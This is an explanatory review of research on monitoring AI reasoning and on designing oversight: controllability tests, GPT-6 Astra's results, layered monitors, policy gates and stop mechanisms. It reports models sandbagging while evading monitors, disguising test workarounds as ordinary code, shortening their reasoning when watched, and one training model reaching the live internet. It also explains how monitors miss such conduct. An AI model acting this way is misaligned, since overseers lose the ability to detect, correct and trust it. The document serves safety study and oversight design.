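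These tests could still miss small effects. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with "blind" graders, which didn't see it, about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. That comparison could miss a grader that the reasoning swayed 1% of the time. The affected graders scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, and the reviewer guesses that its training covered ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning swayed 1% of those scores, training on up to 1.5 billion tokens could have put some pressure on the reasoning.

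The reviewer also describes how training could hide something important without changing the monitorability score. Suppose a model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the graded attempts, and the grader penalizes the model only in those attempts. (They would be about one in 67,000 of all attempts; the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to leave out those mentions and otherwise reason as before. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed mentions of misaligned goals, or something similarly worrying, at perhaps 3%.

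Even then, the model's reasoning would probably reveal any attempt to do damage. But developers would lose early evidence that the model has such goals, which they might need when deciding whether to release it or train a successor on its outputs.

OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in several experiments, nearly all of which had more affected samples than any released model. The properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties, but rare admissions might respond to training at a different rate. The published evidence would not satisfy a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

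According to the review, Anthropic made the same mistake as OpenAI, exposing the reasoning to graders in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Avoiding these accidents may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. Redwood Research points out that developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on habits that make reasoning harder to monitor. Rewards for good-looking outputs can also affect the reasoning, even if graders see only the outputs.

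### Models that can shape their reasoning

Reasoning controllability is a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request. An overseer would prefer it to be low, because a model that can leave a word out of its reasoning when asked may also be able to leave out a plan.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduces a test called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain keyword. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in its reasoning 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% in its final output. No frontier model at the time scored above 15.4% for its reasoning, although The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports 36.1% for the older Claude 3.7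 Sonnet.

The models usually interpreted the instruction correctly. GPT-5.2, which was told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, wrote in its reasoning that this was a mistake, and then used the word four more times.

In the two families of open models that OpenAI compared, larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, though the gains tapered off with size. Longer reasoning reduced control, which is good for overseers because hard tasks tend to need long reasoning. Reinforcement learning also reduced control, cutting one 7-billion-parameter model's score by more than a factor of ten as it trained on mathematics. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points.

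*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) reported higher rates in October, including 50% for the open model GLM-5.2 when it was given only an instruction.

They also tested whether controllability predicts monitorability, which earlier work had mostly assumed. They scored 12 models for controllability on eight kinds of instruction and for monitorability on six of the tests from Guan and colleagues, using a monitor that saw the reasoning but not the final answer. They compared the models' rankings on each pair of measures. A rank correlation of 1 means that the most controllable models are also the most monitorable, and −1 means the reverse. If controllability simply made models harder to monitor, all the correlations should be negative.

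| What the monitor had to detect | Six instructions to add or restyle text | Two instructions to leave something out |
|---|---|---|
| The method used on a physics problem | 0.29 to 0.74 | −0.55 and −0.37 |
| The influence of a hint on a science answer | 0.01 to 0.43 | −0.35 and −0.13 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | Mostly weak | Mostly weak |
| The influence of stored facts about the user on advice | Mostly weak | Mostly weak |
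| Misleading answers about a missing image | Mixed | Weakly negative |
| The influence of a suggestion on a moral judgment | Positive | Positive |

On the physics problems, models that are good at avoiding a word or the first person were harder to monitor, while those good at writing in capitals or numbering their sentences were, if anything, easier. This makes sense, since leaving something out is closer to what a model would have to do to hide it.

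The evidence is thin, though. With only 12 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even the correlation of −0.55 falls short, and it is one of 48. On three of the six tests, nearly all the models scored either very well or very badly, which makes their ranking unreliable. Van Deventer and colleagues call the results descriptive. They also found that many failures on the formatting tasks came at the first word, because models tend to open their reasoning with stock phrases. A low score may therefore show only that a model has trouble starting differently, so it is weak evidence that the model couldn't leave things out later.

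### Models that need less written reasoning

A model can also become harder to monitor without disguising its reasoning, if it can do more of the work before it writes anything. The monitor can then check only the model's actions. Written reasoning already tends to matter least on problems that a model can solve from the prompt alone, and stronger models can solve more of these problems.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study from November, looked at how four parts of a model's development affect two proxies for monitorability: what the model can do without written reasoning, and reasoning controllability.

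Better pretraining improved what models could do without written reasoning. The study measures pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers can't easily give up lower perplexity, even though it contributes to the problem, because a model that predicts text better is generally more capable.

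Some changes to the architecture also reduced the need for written reasoning. A design called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, sends information through some of the layers several times before each token, instead of once. If ten layers run four times each, the model gets 40 layers' worth of serial computation before its next token. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra. According to the article, the method can greatly reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, but some reasoning steps then never appear as text.

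Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data, however, could increase controllability. This seems to conflict with the March study, in which reinforcement learning reduced it, but that result came from one small model trained on mathematics, whereas OpenAI's frontier models go through far more varied training. The effect of reinforcement learning probably depends on the model and on what the training rewards.

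Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, but acknowledge that both proxies are imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that, in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, which fits the mixed correlations across 12 models. The growth in what models can do without written reasoning supports the conclusion more strongly, because a better monitor may recognize a euphemism but can't read a step that the model never wrote.

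### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) shows both proxies worsening in a single model generation. It includes tests by OpenAI and by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The time horizon in the last row of the table is how long a person takes to solve the competition mathematics problems that the model solves half the time without writing any reasoning.

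| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI, 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. AISI warns that the time horizon may be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also warns that its tests were short and did not cover agents working on tasks.

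The results also got worse on the monitorability tests, in which nobody asked Astra to hide anything. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap between the two models mostly disappeared at longer lengths. Developers may therefore be able to recover some monitorability by having Astra reason longer, at a higher cost.

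Length is only part of the explanation. When a patient's self-diagnosis swayed Astra's medical answers, the reasoning often appeared to justify them independently. Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the reasoning could miss an influence that the answer disclosed. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not consider Astra's wording proof of deliberate concealment.

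Monitors that saw only actions scored higher on Astra than on its predecessor. Part of that gain came from Astra hiding confidential figures less skilfully in one sabotage test, rather than from better monitoring. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra than on its predecessor.

OpenAI also told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to deliberately answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly and to avoid detection. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. In another test, just learning that a monitor would read its reasoning led Astra to write much less of it.

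But Astra could not hide reasoning that it needed. OpenAI had it secretly solve mathematics problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens while it did a coding job. A monitor with access to everything detected this every time. This supports the argument from necessity, although that argument covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing. Reasoning can also help with a harmful task without revealing the purpose, for example by working through an ordinary technical problem that is part of the task.

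The cause of the decline is still unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, and quite confident that the architecture did not cause the rise in controllability. The architecture could still have contributed to the rise in Astra's ability to do tasks without written reasoning, an ability that OpenAI found to be correlated with controllability.

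AISI had raised the general problem before Astra's release, in *Loss of Oversight: How AI Systems May Become Harder to Audit, Monitor, and Investigate* (May 2026). As the title indicates, the concern extends beyond catching misbehavior as it happens to the evidence that auditors need before deployment and investigators need after an incident. By December, AISI's tests of unreleased models indicated that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

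AISI found that Astra's raw reasoning was more compressed than its predecessors', with more unclear phrases, though most of it was still understandable. It also found that the summaries outside users rely on were often unavailable, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyberattacks. An outside overseer can therefore lose access to the reasoning even if the developer can still read it.

Giving a monitor more text can also make it miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which AISI used a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to check records of GPT-6 Astra's work. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. An ideal monitor could ignore unhelpful text, so the extra misses came from how this one used the reasoning. It may have accepted GPT-6 Astra's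 justifications, or overlooked the same problems because the two models belong to the same family. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the result or give the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The figures also don't include false alarms, which the reasoning may have reduced.

### Training models to write informative reasoning

Training can also make a model's reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its own output. Calculating this reward doesn't require a monitor, so the model isn't rewarded for fooling one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three.

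The method rewards information about the output as a whole, which need not include whether the output is bad. In these experiments both kinds of information seem to have improved, since monitors also got better at predicting unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. The training also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, so it might give overseers somewhat more control as well as better warnings. But these were test models, and nobody has shown that the method works on a frontier model or that its effects last through the rest of training.

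### Reasoning carried in internal vectors

A model with recurrent depth still writes tokens. Developers could go further and let a model carry its reasoning from one step to the next as vectors, the lists of numbers that make up its activations, instead of words. The overseer would then be able to read only the prompt and the answer.

The causal diagram still applies, with the vectors as the mediator (M). Researchers can patch the vectors, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did in the lookup experiment, and see whether the output (Y) changes. Patching can replace text editing as a test of whether an intermediate state affects the answer. With a well-chosen pair of runs, researchers can also learn which fact that state carries.

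These tests can't replace reading the model's reasoning. The lookup experiment depended on knowing in advance which answer each swap should produce. An overseer looking for a plan that nobody foresaw has no second run to copy from and no predicted answer to check. A large effect would show that a vector affects the output, but not what the vector represents. Each test also takes at least one more run of the model, which would have to finish before the model acts to serve as a warning.

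Editing would also become harder. To correct a checklist item stored in a vector, the teacher in the earlier example would need to know which numbers represent that item and what to change them to. Pushing the activations in a chosen direction is not a reliable substitute, since it barely affected the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested.

If a model's reasoning were all in vectors, detectors that check its activations, such as those OpenAI now uses, could still flag signs of misbehaviour that developers trained them to recognise. But the automated investigators that follow up those flags would have to judge them mostly from the model's actions.

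## How should monitoring be designed if editing the reasoning is unreliable?

If corrections to the reasoning often fail, nothing important should depend on the model following them. Overseers can still monitor the reasoning for warning signs. A separate check can examine the output or action itself, a program can make the decisions that must follow from an approved step, and a switch outside the model can end the run.

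AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) treats monitoring as combining evidence. It defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its "actions, outputs, and other available evidence", the last of which includes its reasoning. When monitoring detects a problem, it triggers an automatic safeguard or a human review. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, likewise describe monitors that read an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, alongside ordinary security and network monitoring. Some properties these monitors depend on are weakening faster than AISI expected, so a design that relies on a single source of evidence could stop working with the next model.

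### What a quiet monitor is worth

Guan and colleagues found that monitors reading the reasoning did better than monitors reading only the actions, which is the main argument for using the reasoning as a warning. Overseers can rely less on the absence of a warning. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, 20 of the 875 unflagged runs (2.3%) are bad. But a monitor caught only about 11% of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate mistakes. If the monitor in the example caught 11 of the 100 bad runs, 89 of the 944 unflagged runs (9.4%) would be bad, hardly better than the 10% with no monitor.

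Overseers can be justified in stopping an action when a monitor flags the model's reasoning, but they shouldn't waive approval that an action would otherwise need because the monitor found nothing alarming. They also have reason to leave alarming sentences in the reasoning, since deleting them or training the model not to write them can remove the warning without changing the behaviour.

### What the answer leaves out

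In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured how much an overseer misses by reading only the answer. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, each paired with misleading hints of six kinds, such as a professor's endorsement or an answer supposedly taken from a stolen key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

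| Where the model mentioned the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A monitor that read only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in about 67% of these cases, though in most of those the reasoning did mention it. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have found a mention in 87.8% of the cases, and reading the answers as well would have added just 48 more.

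The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The share also depended on the hint. Models were fairly open about following a professor (38.7% mentioned it only in the reasoning) and much less open about following an answer presented as their own earlier one (72.2%).

Part of the gap comes from the format of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B often answered with a single letter, which left no room to mention the hint, and none of its 819 answers mentioned it. Asking for an explanation wouldn't necessarily help. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that the medical facts supported option B. It then chose the hinted option D and justified it with an explanation about diluted urine that was not in its reasoning.

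The keyword search misses paraphrases, and ordinary words on its list, such as "source" and "pattern", can appear for unrelated reasons in reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint as influenced, without subtracting those the model would have given anyway, so some of the 11.8% may be ordinary mistakes, where the hint had no influence for the model to mention. The analysis leaves out responses in which the model resisted the hint, so it gives no false-alarm rate, even though a model that mentions the professor and then rejects his answer would trigger the same keyword.

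### Three layers

Young concludes that a complete monitoring system needs at least three layers, which read the answer, the reasoning and the activations.

| Layer | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Influence that the model admits to the user | Influence that the model leaves out, or covers with an invented justification |
| Reasoning | Influence that the model writes down before answering | Influence that it never writes down, or that a persuasive argument obscures |
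| Activations | Signs of influence that never reach the text | Patterns that the detector's developers did not train it to recognise |

Young proposed the activation layer for the 1,236 silent cases but did not test it, so how many it would catch is unknown.

Adding monitoring layers also helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. The reasoning contained no mention in 12.2% of cases, and the answer contained none in 67.2%. If those misses were independent, both would occur in 8.2% of cases, or 862. The actual number was 1,236, about 43% higher, because models that left the mention out of one tended to leave it out of the other.

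As of October 2026, OpenAI's system uses similar layers in a different order, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. OpenAI runs the activation detectors first and accepts some false alarms so that they miss less. A reviewing model then reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and passes anything suspicious to an investigating agent, which can check what an evaluation was for or run code in an isolated environment. For frontier training runs and internal use of its coding agent, OpenAI skips the activation detectors and starts with the reviewing model.

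OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the activation detectors let through. If an agent's misconduct is spread over n separately sampled pieces of activity, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If reviewers check a random 5% of a model's actions, they have a 5% chance of seeing a single harmful act and a 64% chance of seeing at least one of twenty. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a long campaign that the detectors fail to recognise, but it will usually miss a single destructive command.

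### Checking the action and fixing the rule

A monitor should be able to judge an action without the model's account of it. AISI's simulated monitor missed more violations when it saw the full reasoning as well as the actions. Human reviewers may have the same weakness. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who argue that reviewers tend to accept a coding agent's explanation of its work. The agent's code and tests also accumulate in the codebase that later reviewers use to judge what is normal, so its blind spots can end up in the tests meant to catch them.

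An overseer could have one monitor judge only the actions and another read the reasoning, and stop the run if either raises a flag. The first monitor doesn't see the reasoning, so misleading reasoning can't keep it from flagging an action. Using both monitors causes more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of good runs, together they flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they wrongly flag the same runs.

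Some decisions, such as a grade based on a checklist, have to follow from a step that a person has approved. For these, a program should apply the rule, as in Somov and colleagues' tool experiment, provided that following the approved step matters more than letting the model recover from a bad one.

The same idea works for actions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems while they run. One is a policy gate, a program that specifies which actions an agent may take, under what conditions and with what inputs. A shop could let its agent refund up to £50 and require a person's approval above that. The agent may write a convincing case for refunding £500, but the gate checks only the amount. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer some of the parts needed to build a policy gate.

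Ansari rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of attacker, from an unskilled user to a highly capable company running the model. Policy gates were rated adequate against two, partly adequate against four, inadequate against three and not applicable to the other three. These ratings are one researcher's judgments, though a second rater checked the readiness of seven of the 20 mechanisms and mostly agreed. The more useful finding for an overseer is that controls outside a model can survive fine-tuning that removes the safeguards trained into it.

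### A stop that works without the model

A model may not follow text telling it to halt, so a dependable stop ends the process, cuts the network connection or revokes the agent's passwords. Ansari found that two of the three main providers in the survey offer a way to suspend or revoke a running deployment.

Someone also has to be responsible for using it. According to Help Net Security, Oxford and SaferAI researchers pieced together a generic frontier developer from disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found no named person or team in the public record with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model there. One named role could approve temporary use of a model before an audit had finished, but no named role could withdraw it. The companies may have assigned these jobs privately, but outsiders can't check.

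The whole chain has to work for a warning to prevent harm:

P(harm prevented) = P(flag) × P(response in time | flag) × P(stop works | response in time)

If the monitor flags 90% of dangerous runs, staff respond in time to 90% of those flags, and the stop works 95% of the time, the system prevents about 77% of the harm. Improving the monitor to 99% raises this to only 85%.

OpenAI's recent response times are encouraging. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped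 their test environment.

### Who can see the reasoning

OpenAI can build monitors for its models' raw reasoning because it runs the models, but its customers usually can't. Ansari used documentation saved on 22 May 2026 to compare what providers returned to customers.

| Provider | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasoning, a summary of it, or only a signature, depending on the setting |
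| OpenAI | Summaries only |
| Google Vertex AI | Full reasoning in its web console, but only a signature through the programming interface |

Amazon's Bedrock service passes on whatever the underlying provider supplies. Ansari describes Anthropic's fullest setting as raw reasoning. That description needs the most care, because switching reasoning on does not guarantee that the text comes back unsummarised. Providers also change these settings, so a customer should ask what a particular model returns today.

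A summary of a model's reasoning is weaker evidence than the full reasoning text, because another model selects what to keep. Editing the summary is also useless, because the original model doesn't continue from it. AISI's tests of Astra showed that summaries can also be missing in long tasks.

Signatures are a further obstacle to editing the reasoning. Anthropic signs blocks of reasoning so that, when a customer sends one back, its system can verify that Claude wrote it. An overseer's correction would change the signed text, so it should fail the check just as tampering would. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing.

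Unless the customer uses an open-weight model, the provider has to monitor the reasoning, although the customer knows better what the agent should be doing. For example, a hospital might recognise that a harmless-looking database query breaks its rules, but only the provider can read the model's reasoning for it. Unless they share what they see, each lacks evidence that the other has.

### Testing edits before relying on them

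An organisation that still wants to edit a model's reasoning can first test whether editing works on its own model and task. As in Somov and colleagues' experiments, testers choose problems where each edit implies a known result, apply corrections and counterfactual edits to the model's saved reasoning, and have the model continue from the edited text.

Overseers also need two kinds of rerun without edits. In the first, the model starts again from the prompt, which shows whether editing works better than trying again. In the second, the model receives its original reasoning unchanged, in the same way it received the edited text. This shows whether the content of the edit affects the output or whether resubmitting the reasoning is enough to change it. The translation experiments lacked this second comparison.

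Suppose 62 of 100 corrected runs reach the result that the correction implies, compared with 20 of 100 reruns from the prompt. Editing adds 42 percentage points, so control is 0.42. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.063

which gives a 95% interval of about 30 to 54 points. This assumes 100 separate problems; ten runs on each of ten problems would tell the testers less. If the model also reached the right result 50 times out of 100 with its old reasoning unaltered, the content of the corrections would account for only 12 of the 42 points, and a difference that small could be chance.

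Testers should score corrections and counterfactual edits separately. If 80 of 100 counterfactual edits worked, pooling them with the corrections would give a success rate of 71%, but an overseer who fixes mistakes would still succeed only 62% of the time. Someone would have to check every result to find the 38% that failed. They should read the whole output, because fixing one error sometimes made a translation worse overall.

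Editing is easiest to test on problems where every edit implies a known result, but it is least needed there because a program could apply the rule instead. The score is mainly useful as a guide to similar tasks without a fixed rule, such as written feedback on an essay, and it may not carry over to them. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a model that ignores a corrected checklist is unlikely to do better with a corrected paragraph. The organisation also has to repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model.

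### Safety cases that rely on monitoring

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning has to establish that the model can't do anything dangerous without writing its reasoning down, and that a monitor would detect any written reasoning that enables the model to do something dangerous.

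GPT-6 Astra's results on mathematics without written reasoning mean that developers can no longer assume that hard tasks require text. A developer could argue that a monitor would catch long secret calculations, because OpenAI's monitor always did, but could not argue the same for deliberate mistakes, which it mostly missed.

The argument therefore needs support from action checks, limits on access and a tested way to stop the model, each with its own evidence. The licensing statement that Li and colleagues propose would show which steps in the argument rest on evidence and which on assumption. The statement also has to cover training, since the model that reached the internet in September had not been released. OpenAI's monitoring during training fits this approach because it uses both the model's reasoning and its tool use as evidence.

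### Delay, false alarms and staff time

Help Net Security reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents came about 30 minutes after a session, and that Anthropic also reviewed its agents' sessions only afterwards. A risk score could appear after staff had merged the code. OpenAI has since begun checking its coding agent at the end of each turn and is moving towards checking it at least every 30 minutes.

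Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that an ordinary business, such as a bank, would soon find it impractical to store and process logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool use by its agents. The records would also be scattered among companies that don't share them. They cite Anthropic's finding that real-time classifiers can add more than 20% to the cost of running a model, which is close to OpenAI's estimate for its own monitoring.

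People then have to review the flagged runs. The monitor in the earlier example halts about 500 good runs in 10,000. At ten minutes each, clearing them takes 83 hours, or a working week for two people, to find eight bad runs. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% report burnout. Anthropic's layered system reduces the load on staff to about thirty summaries a week, which makes the automated filtering before human review more important.

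Pressure to cut these costs can gradually weaken the system. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that companies remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. But a rule against a rare disaster should almost never flag anything, so a lack of flags is no reason to drop it. Testers can check whether the rule still works by staging the event it is meant to catch.

Overseers can save most of the delay and staff time on easily reversed actions by reviewing them afterward. They can review an agent's draft later, but they should approve a payment or a transfer of customer data before it happens. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. A review 30 minutes after the action would have shortened the exposure, but only a check beforehand could have prevented it.
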